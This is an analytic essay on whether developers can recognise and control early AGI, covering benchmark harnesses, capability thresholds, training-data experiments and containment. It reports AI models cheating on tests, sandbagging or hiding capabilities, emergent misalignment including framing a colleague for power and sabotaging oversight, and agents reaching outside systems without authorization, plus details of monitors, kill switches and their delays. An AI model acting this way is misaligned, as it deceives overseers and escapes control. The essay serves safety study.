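Much of the argument was about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

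The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that controls a model's tools and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them. The weights were the same in both. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

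The Standard harness is the fair one for comparing companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% in it, so even Astra's lower score was a very large improvement. But a developer that wants to know what it has built should pay more attention to the higher score, because the developer (or a thief, or a customer) can use whichever harness works best. The Provider Adapter also seems fair for this purpose, since a person playing one of these games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

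ARC Prize still refused to call Astra AGI. It had said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it described the games as narrow, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness. People can solve all the games, so a system that can't is missing something people have. Solving them is weaker evidence for a claim of AGI, because the system may still be missing a great deal.

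Other critics doubted OpenAI's numbers in general. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy spoke of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its launch post after publishing it. For example, the rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The Next Web also reports a more innocent explanation from Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel, who said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the configuration and grading are still changing.

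The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score as Sol on its general index at launch. Astra ranked lower than Sol on the firm's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science. That test is closer to the charter's definition than any puzzle game is.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, nevertheless announced that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* contrasts this with the view of Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who calls present systems "jagged AGI", superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Mollick's description fits the results better. If ability stays this uneven, a system may never go from well below people to level with them on a single day. It would pass them at programming in one year and at customer support in another, so its developers could not point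 to a definite moment when it became AGI.

### What tests can miss

Developers could cope with uneven abilities if they could measure each one well. But METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete is running out of range. METR gives a model tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

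Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which P is 50%.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To see why, suppose that b is 1 and that the longest tasks are ten tasks of 16 hours each. If a model completes eight of them, the formula gives a horizon of 64 hours. If it completes nine, the horizon is 144 hours. One more success more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are far longer than any task the model was tested on.

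Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. If a model gets the required result by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, a tester can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. METR published three different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. None of these choices is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task as intended, and finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill.

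Low scores can also come from a poor set-up. Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so a developer has to finish at least part of the training and then test it. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff were puzzled by how badly Sol did on ARC-AGI-3, since it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when they let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, much as in the later tests of Astra. Without retraining, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

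Someone outside the company may even be the first to discover what a model can do. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A test result is therefore a minimum, since the model might do more with better tools or more effort from the testers. A company could test a new model in a mediocre harness, class it as an ordinary improvement and release it, then learn from a customer how capable it is.

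A model might also conceal what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of being tested more often, than Anthropic believes. Better harnesses don't help much, because a model that recognizes a test can deliberately do badly in any harness.

However, a company's own staff use its model every day, which gives the company evidence that benchmarks don't provide. A system that could do most of their work would be hard to overlook. This is probably the best reason to think that the second premise is roughly true. But the staff would notice only after the company had given them the model, with tools and permissions, and the restrictions should have been in place before then. They would also be comparing it with last month's model, which may have been nearly as good.

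### Safeguards without a definition of AGI

Developers may not need to recognize AGI. They can list specific abilities that would be dangerous, decide in advance how to tell when a model has one of them, and commit to having certain safeguards ready by then. These points are called capability thresholds. They work well for jagged systems, because a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon needs safeguards against that even if it is bad at customer support.

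Thresholds also address the worry about takeoff more directly than any definition of AGI does. Takeoff depends most on AI's ability to speed up AI research, which a system might gain well before it matched people at most cognitive tasks. Anthropic has a threshold for this ability. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

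It has been hard to tell when the company reaches that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already too easy for its models by February 2026, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. In its August risk report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on that report, describes Anthropic as noticeably less confident this time, because the company's best task-based tests no longer separated one model from the next. Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

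Anthropic gave METR access to a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

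These two findings are consistent. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so a company should cross it while risk is still low and there is time to act. But Anthropic may have crossed it while reporting that it hadn't.

The margin was very small. Rodriguez reports that when METR worked through Anthropic's private numbers, the speed-up came out at 1.97. Nobody can measure research progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's separate estimate for the year to October was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

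A company can handle this uncertainty by deciding beforehand whether it would rather act too early or too late. If it waits until the whole interval is above 2, it will usually act late. Acting as soon as the top of the interval passes 2 seems clearly better, even though the company will sometimes tighten security when the true figure is only 1.5. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and having it a few months early does little harm beyond the cost.

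Checking also took time. Almost four months passed between July 15 and the publication of METR's review, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models in that period, according to dates in The Indian Express. Other people also have limited means of checking METR. In its companion study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

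Anthropic appears to have changed its position since. Rodriguez reports that the company, in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, states that it has now crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. If so, its developers found out roughly where they were, though perhaps some months late. That supports a weak form of the second premise. How much the delay matters depends on how fast takeoff goes. The company had not announced what it would do, only that it was evaluating the implications.

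Some observers expect companies to learn what they have built and not act on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects companies to take precautions with a model that seems obviously risky, even if it is technically below the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. The revision isn't by itself evidence of bad faith, since a company whose tests have stopped working needs new criteria, but it makes it harder to hold the company to its original promise.

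Even a safeguard that a company introduces on time may not work. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, filters meant to block help with making biological weapons. In the August 2026 report it disclosed that it had not run them on its contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web covered the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic took nearly a year to notice the gap, even though it had identified the danger and built a defence against it.

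## What control over training inputs gives developers

The argument's third premise is that the project chooses what its system learns from. This is true of the leading developers, at least in the sense that nobody else makes the choice. The more important question is whether choosing what a system learns from lets developers choose what it becomes. People who think it does tend to compare a new AI to a child, who turns out well or badly depending largely on upbringing.

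### The child analogy

"Safe Baby AGI" based its optimism on a system that has no experience when people first switch it on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has described a similar research approach called EXPAI, in which developers would "grow an agent from baby beginnings" and monitor it closely as it learned.

A language model has already learned from a large amount of text by the time anyone uses it. Even the small research models described below trained on about 550 billion tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 3,100 years to read that much. Some of the text is material no parent would choose for a child, such as propaganda, instructions for fraud, and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Post-training therefore starts with a model that can already write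 as a doctor, a con artist or a fictional killer robot, and developers reward it for consistently writing as a helpful assistant.

The analogy with parenting is partly right. Developers choose the examples, tasks and rewards in post-training, and they decide which of several trained versions to keep. Unlike parents, they can save a copy of a model before each stage of training and go back to it if something goes wrong. They can also train two models that differ in only one training input and compare the results, which is how researchers have learned most of what they know about the effects of training inputs.

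### Removing dangerous knowledge

Control over training data has worked most clearly for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strong filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

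O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the original. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test that never shows the model the options side by side. The models trained on the filtered text did no better than chance on the harder test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

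The filtered models also resisted learning the missing biology when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of text) on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. Filtering probably holds up better because a model with an added safeguard still has the dangerous knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

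However, filtering a topic out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using information about it supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the abstract of a relevant paper, it answered questions about the paper well. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

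O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI rewrite the dangerous documents to make them false, then added these versions to the training data. The models often scored better on the subject as a result, though the false documents should have made them worse at it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit hints in the questions. Without testing, a developer would have believed that the false documents were helping.

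Filtering training data can help keep specific facts from a customer or someone who steals the model. It would probably do less to control an AGI, which could look up the missing facts or work them out. Developers also can't filter out abilities they want the system to have. If they want it to do AI research, they have to let it learn programming and machine learning, the skills that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

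### Changing what the text says about AI

Developers would also like to choose how a model behaves. Models may behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights each. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI and stories about evil intelligent machines, which cut 9.3% of pretraining documents. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents to the web text, about 1% of the total, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI characters in one model's synthetic documents misbehaved when the stakes were high, while those in the other's considered misbehaving and decided against it.

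They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it serve the model's own. "Misaligned" here means choosing the action that goes against what the developers or the public would want. Some scenarios came from articles and others from textbooks. Tice and colleagues had written thousands of synthetic documents about situations like those in the article scenarios, but none for the textbook scenarios.

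| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents also improved the results in the textbook column, which are more convincing because they show that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The effect also survived post-training. After all four models had gone through the same post-training and been instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. Developers could do this cheaply, since adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.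 Adding them lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that random picking would score, so it may have hardly understood the scenarios. The synthetic documents may have taught the model which answer people expect of an AI. Choosing between two written options is also very different from doing a week's work with access to a company's computers. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they didn't use the reward-based training on reasoning that frontier developers now rely on.

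Changing the training inputs clearly changed the models' behaviour, but some of the changes were the opposite of what a developer would expect. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of that behaviour later. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI got slightly worse during post-training, perhaps because the safety examples in that stage were about other dangers, such as toxic language.

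### Description against demonstration

Frontier developers use a similar method, called alignment midtraining, in which they train a model on documents about how it should behave before post-training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with up to 110 billion weights in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter and choose the qualified crews that have had the least work, or it can hire the cheapest crew.

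Researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either following the charter or minimising cost. When they tested it on cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, it followed the charter 90% of the time. As a developer would hope, the documents had determined how the model resolved the ambiguity in the examples.

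They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter favoured, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time.

This is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples didn't indicate which motive was right. The 164 were the only demonstrations that bore on the question, and they all favored the same motive. It is still worrying that 164 short demonstrations outweighed so much description. Real post-training data contains mistakes, and the open-source collection that Tice and colleagues used has 2.15 million conversations, of which 2% would be 43,000. Nobody could check all of those by hand for examples that happen to reward the wrong motive.

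Talking to the model would not have revealed the problem. In ordinary conversation, the model that had switched to cheap crews recalled and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it. When Baines and colleagues trained a different model with rewards, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and still picked the cheapest crew.

They also tested compliance with rules that a model reads about but never sees in its post-training examples, by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning. Midtraining raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when they also removed worked examples of those clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This matters for AGI because developers can't demonstrate good behaviour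 in every situation that a new and very capable system might meet.

Other results are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, an Anthropic study found that training on documents about the company's written principles improved behaviour in tests unlike the training, and that the improvement persisted through later training with rewards. An OpenAI study found that such effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once, in a simple invented setting, and they expect frontier developers to have better methods than the published ones. Their experiments show how midtraining can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails at a competent company.

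### Narrow training with broad effects

In these experiments the developers at least affected the behaviour they were trying to change. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training on one narrow task can also change unrelated behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and extends it.

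Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, found the same thing with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each subject, fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers, and then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers, which are the most likely to get past a reviewer, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

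Wang and colleagues also got the effect by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it can't contain a description of an evil character. They took this as a sign that the model already had some representation of such a character and that training had only made it more active.

To look for it, they broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each a pattern that tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They picked out the features that had become more active after the bad training and turned each one up and down. Ten had especially strong effects, including one they called the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made an ordinary model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. Some of the reasoning models also generated reasoning text that described them as playing a "bad boy" character.

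This explanation fits what the child analogy leaves out. The model has read a great deal about untrustworthy characters, and it gives bad car advice the way one of them would. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. A search of a million web documents for text that matched these features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. A developer who adds 6,000 examples therefore also draws on whatever the model associated with them during pretraining, most of which nobody chose.

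Few companies would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but a company could easily reward cheating by accident. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. They told it about ways to cheat, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more likely to misbehave elsewhere. In one test, the model could frame an innocent colleague to get more power. Wang and colleagues had found a milder result with real programming tasks, where cheating led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight but not to broad misalignment.

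Jose and Stastny mostly prevented the spread with a short instruction during training. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. The tasks and rewards were the same, but the instruction changed what cheating implied about the kind of system that would do it. Other researchers who tried this instruction on different models found no measurable benefit, so developers can't rely on it.

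The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably and kept to this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them.

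In a further experiment, documents did work as intended when they linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have unpredictable effects when they have to override an old one. If that holds for larger models, developers will have the most control where pretraining has not already created a strong association.

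### How robust emergent misalignment is

Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes replications in three families of open-weight models and notes that an affected model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A developer who checked only for refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues are more doubtful in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and then seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned a second time.

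Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than claimed. Their criticism of the experiments is fair, but it does not support the case for control. If answer length can determine whether a model appears to recover, then developers who choose examples for their content are also making other choices without knowing it. The possible effect of length also casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' finding that about 200 good examples were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code, at least until somebody repeats that experiment with answers of matched length.

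If training on a little bad advice causes emergent misalignment because the model treats the advice as a sign of bad character, training on good conduct might broadly improve its behavior for the same reason. The results from Tice and colleagues on the textbook scenarios suggest this. But in their tests, the good documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

### Domesticated or grown

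People disagree about what this evidence implies for more capable systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich are optimistic in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will make advanced AI selfish and power-hungry. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some differences affect how many successors they have, and that successors resemble their predecessors. Hendrycks argued that AI systems competing in a market will meet all these conditions.

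Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet these conditions too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but breeders who plan ahead get the traits they select for. So far people decide which models to develop, copy and release, and a model that shows signs of deceit should have fewer successors. Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer because passengers and regulators cared about safety.

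By "domesticated" they mean only that people control reproduction, and they say this doesn't make a system safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems to be lethal. They also accept that if models "went feral" and began copying themselves without supervision, selection could produce what Hendrycks fears. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses critics who think some techniques are already moving in this direction. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. That still seems closer to breeding than to life in the wild, since people chose the benchmarks, though nobody judges each new version.

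The main weakness of the domestication argument is that developers select only on the behaviour they can see. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Suppose that one in five candidate models has some dangerous tendency, and that a test catches 90% of those. About 2.4% of the models that pass will still have the tendency. If the test catches only half, about 11% will. If a developer keeps adjusting the models that fail until they pass, some will pass because they no longer have the tendency and others because the test no longer detects it.

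Boudry and Friederich admit that models are opaque, but point out that breeders succeeded without knowing anything about DNA. Breeders also had accidents, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer can throw out a bad potato, so learning from accidents works as long as the mistakes are small and somebody notices them. This is less reassuring for AI, because a model may be able to hide its faults.

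Boudry and Friederich reply that a model that hides its selfishness to avoid being weeded out must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. This works against Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection creating the selfishness, but not against the view that training can produce unwanted aims directly. Emergent misalignment is a small example of how it might. Their paper also omits the argument from instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry responds that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. That is true, but the claim that a system will keep the motivations its developers gave it is also contested.

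Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, think that developers grow models rather than design them, so controlling a model's inputs doesn't control its goals. This is the same difficulty as with the network that might learn to head for a corner of the maze instead of the exit. *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering*, an older post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of training an AI to bring about whatever makes its cameras show smiling people. An AI that searched widely for ways to do this might find some that had nothing to do with anyone being happy. The same problem arose with the dispatchers, whose ambiguous examples fitted two motives equally well. Which motive the model acted on depended on details elsewhere in its training.

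Both views predict good behaviour on tests that resemble the training, so deciding between them requires evidence from unfamiliar situations. The domestication view would gain support if models trained to be docile in some settings were also docile in very different ones, including when they had no sign that anyone was watching, and if this remained true as they became more capable. The view that models are grown would gain support if they kept stating the right principles and passing the tests they had trained for but then acted on something else, particularly if more capable models did so more often.

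Some results so far, such as the improvement on the textbook scenarios, fit the domestication view. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the others, in which dispatchers endorsed the charter but ignored it, and models approved of cheating but still became misaligned from it. In this second group, researchers were trying to create a conflict and tests caught the bad behaviour each time, so the results don't show that a company's models have stable hidden goals. But they make it hard to believe that developers can choose a model's character simply by choosing its data. Developers can currently change a model's behaviour a great deal, but they often have to test the model to find out how it changed.

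Developers could settle more of this disagreement by writing down, before a training run, how they expect the model to behave in situations unlike any in the training data, and having outsiders check afterwards. If a company's predictions stayed accurate across generations of models, it would have good reason to say that it was choosing what its systems become. If the predictions kept failing, the company would still control the inputs, but the safety of an early AGI would depend much more on where the system ran and what it could access.

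## Where the system runs and what it can reach before release

Before customers can use a new model, it spends weeks or months on computers that its developer owns or rents. The argument's fourth premise is that the developer decides during this time which machines the model runs on and what it can reach from them. Developers clearly choose the machines, since hardly anyone else has enough of them to train a frontier model. Limiting what the model can reach has proved harder. In 2026, agents being tested or trained at several developers acted on outside systems without authorization.

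### The stages of a model's early life

Who can use a model and what it can reach change as it gets closer to release. A company tests a model throughout its training, and staff may start using it before training ends, so the stages before release overlap.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nobody yet, though some engineers can reach the weights | Nothing; it only predicts text |
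| Reinforcement learning | Training software, which research staff supervise | Tools in its practice tasks, and anything those tasks fail to wall off |
| Testing | The company's testers and some outside organisations | Test machines, a few of them with internet access |
| Internal deployment | Employees, sometimes contractors | The company's code, research tools and internal networks |
| Limited outside access | Selected customers and government testers | Those organisations' systems |
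| Public release | Anyone who signs up | Whatever users connect it to |

During pretraining, no system acts on the model's predictions, so the main concern is who can access the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

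The model can first act during reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Developers give it practice tasks called environments, each with tools and a program that scores the result. If the task is to write software, the environment has to run whatever the model writes. Containment therefore depends on how carefully each environment is built, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them.

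Models can be even less restrained during testing. To find out whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, testers need a version that won't refuse to try, so the developer reduces its safeguards. Outside organisations run some of these tests on their own machines, so a new model may be least restrained while it is on a network that its developer didn't set up.

Once staff start using the model in their own work, it gets much wider access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a large gap in public information about this stage. The report describes internally deployed systems as the ones AI researchers outside the companies see and understand least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company may configure its internal systems differently from those it sells, so the public version isn't a reliable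 guide to what staff are using.

Internal use can also extend beyond a few trusted researchers. The lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters affected 133 million chats by contractors. Some models never leave this stage. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one known only as Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web.

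Companies increasingly give a few customers access to a model before everyone else. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited Astra to businesses at first so that those businesses could fix their own vulnerabilities. At this stage the developer still chooses who gets the model, but the customers decide what to connect it to.

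The public usually gets the most restricted version. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### Why the newest models get so much access

A model is far more useful to its developer when it can read the company's code, run experiments and see the results. If the company kept its newest model on a sealed machine and only asked it questions, somebody would have to carry out each suggestion by hand and bring back the result. The newest model is usually the most useful, so its developer has the strongest reason to give it wide access in the same months when the developer has the most control over who can use it.

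OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning its highest-risk work, because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. It had therefore concentrated its monitoring there and did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. Anthropic had also been monitoring its internal coding agents, but it later concluded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, for which it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. At both companies, the serious failures of the summer happened during evaluations, which looked like a safety measure and which the companies had guarded less carefully than the work they considered most dangerous.

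OpenAI caught problems early when it did watch closely. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve.

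OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The test was small and OpenAI assessed the results itself, but this is roughly how optimists expect early control to work.

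Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, though. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If those models run on 10,000 chips, monitoring takes about 2,000 more, which the company could otherwise use for research.

### How long it took to notice

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found that same day that its agents were probably responsible for unauthorized activity at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The activity had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly.

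Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and reported three incidents on July 30. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. That seems fair, since Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review.

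OpenAI had another failure in September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. This time the monitoring system detected it, and a person acknowledged the alert. But according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run failed to stop automatically as expected, staff were confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

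OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room to stop jobs faster. The software that runs a model has to check with Control Room before producing output, so a job can't continue by ignoring an instruction to stop. Once someone decides to stop a job, it can make progress for at most 35 more seconds. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 900 actions in two and a half hours but only three or four in 35 seconds.

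However, the 35 seconds start only after someone has made the decision. Under the procedure it announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The same agent could take about 360 actions in that hour. Control Room fixes the last step, which failed in September, but most of the delay now comes before that step.

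### What the developers stopped, and when they started again

| When in 2026 | What the developer stopped or changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview | It continued from an earlier saved version |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | It rebuilt the system and its review process |
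| July and August | Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations, briefly its internal ones, and higher-risk training environments | It had resumed the evaluations and most training by August 31 |
| July and August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | It restarted its large frontier run on August 28 |
| August 7 | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | It released Astra in stages from September 3 |
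| September | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | It resumed both on October 1 |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
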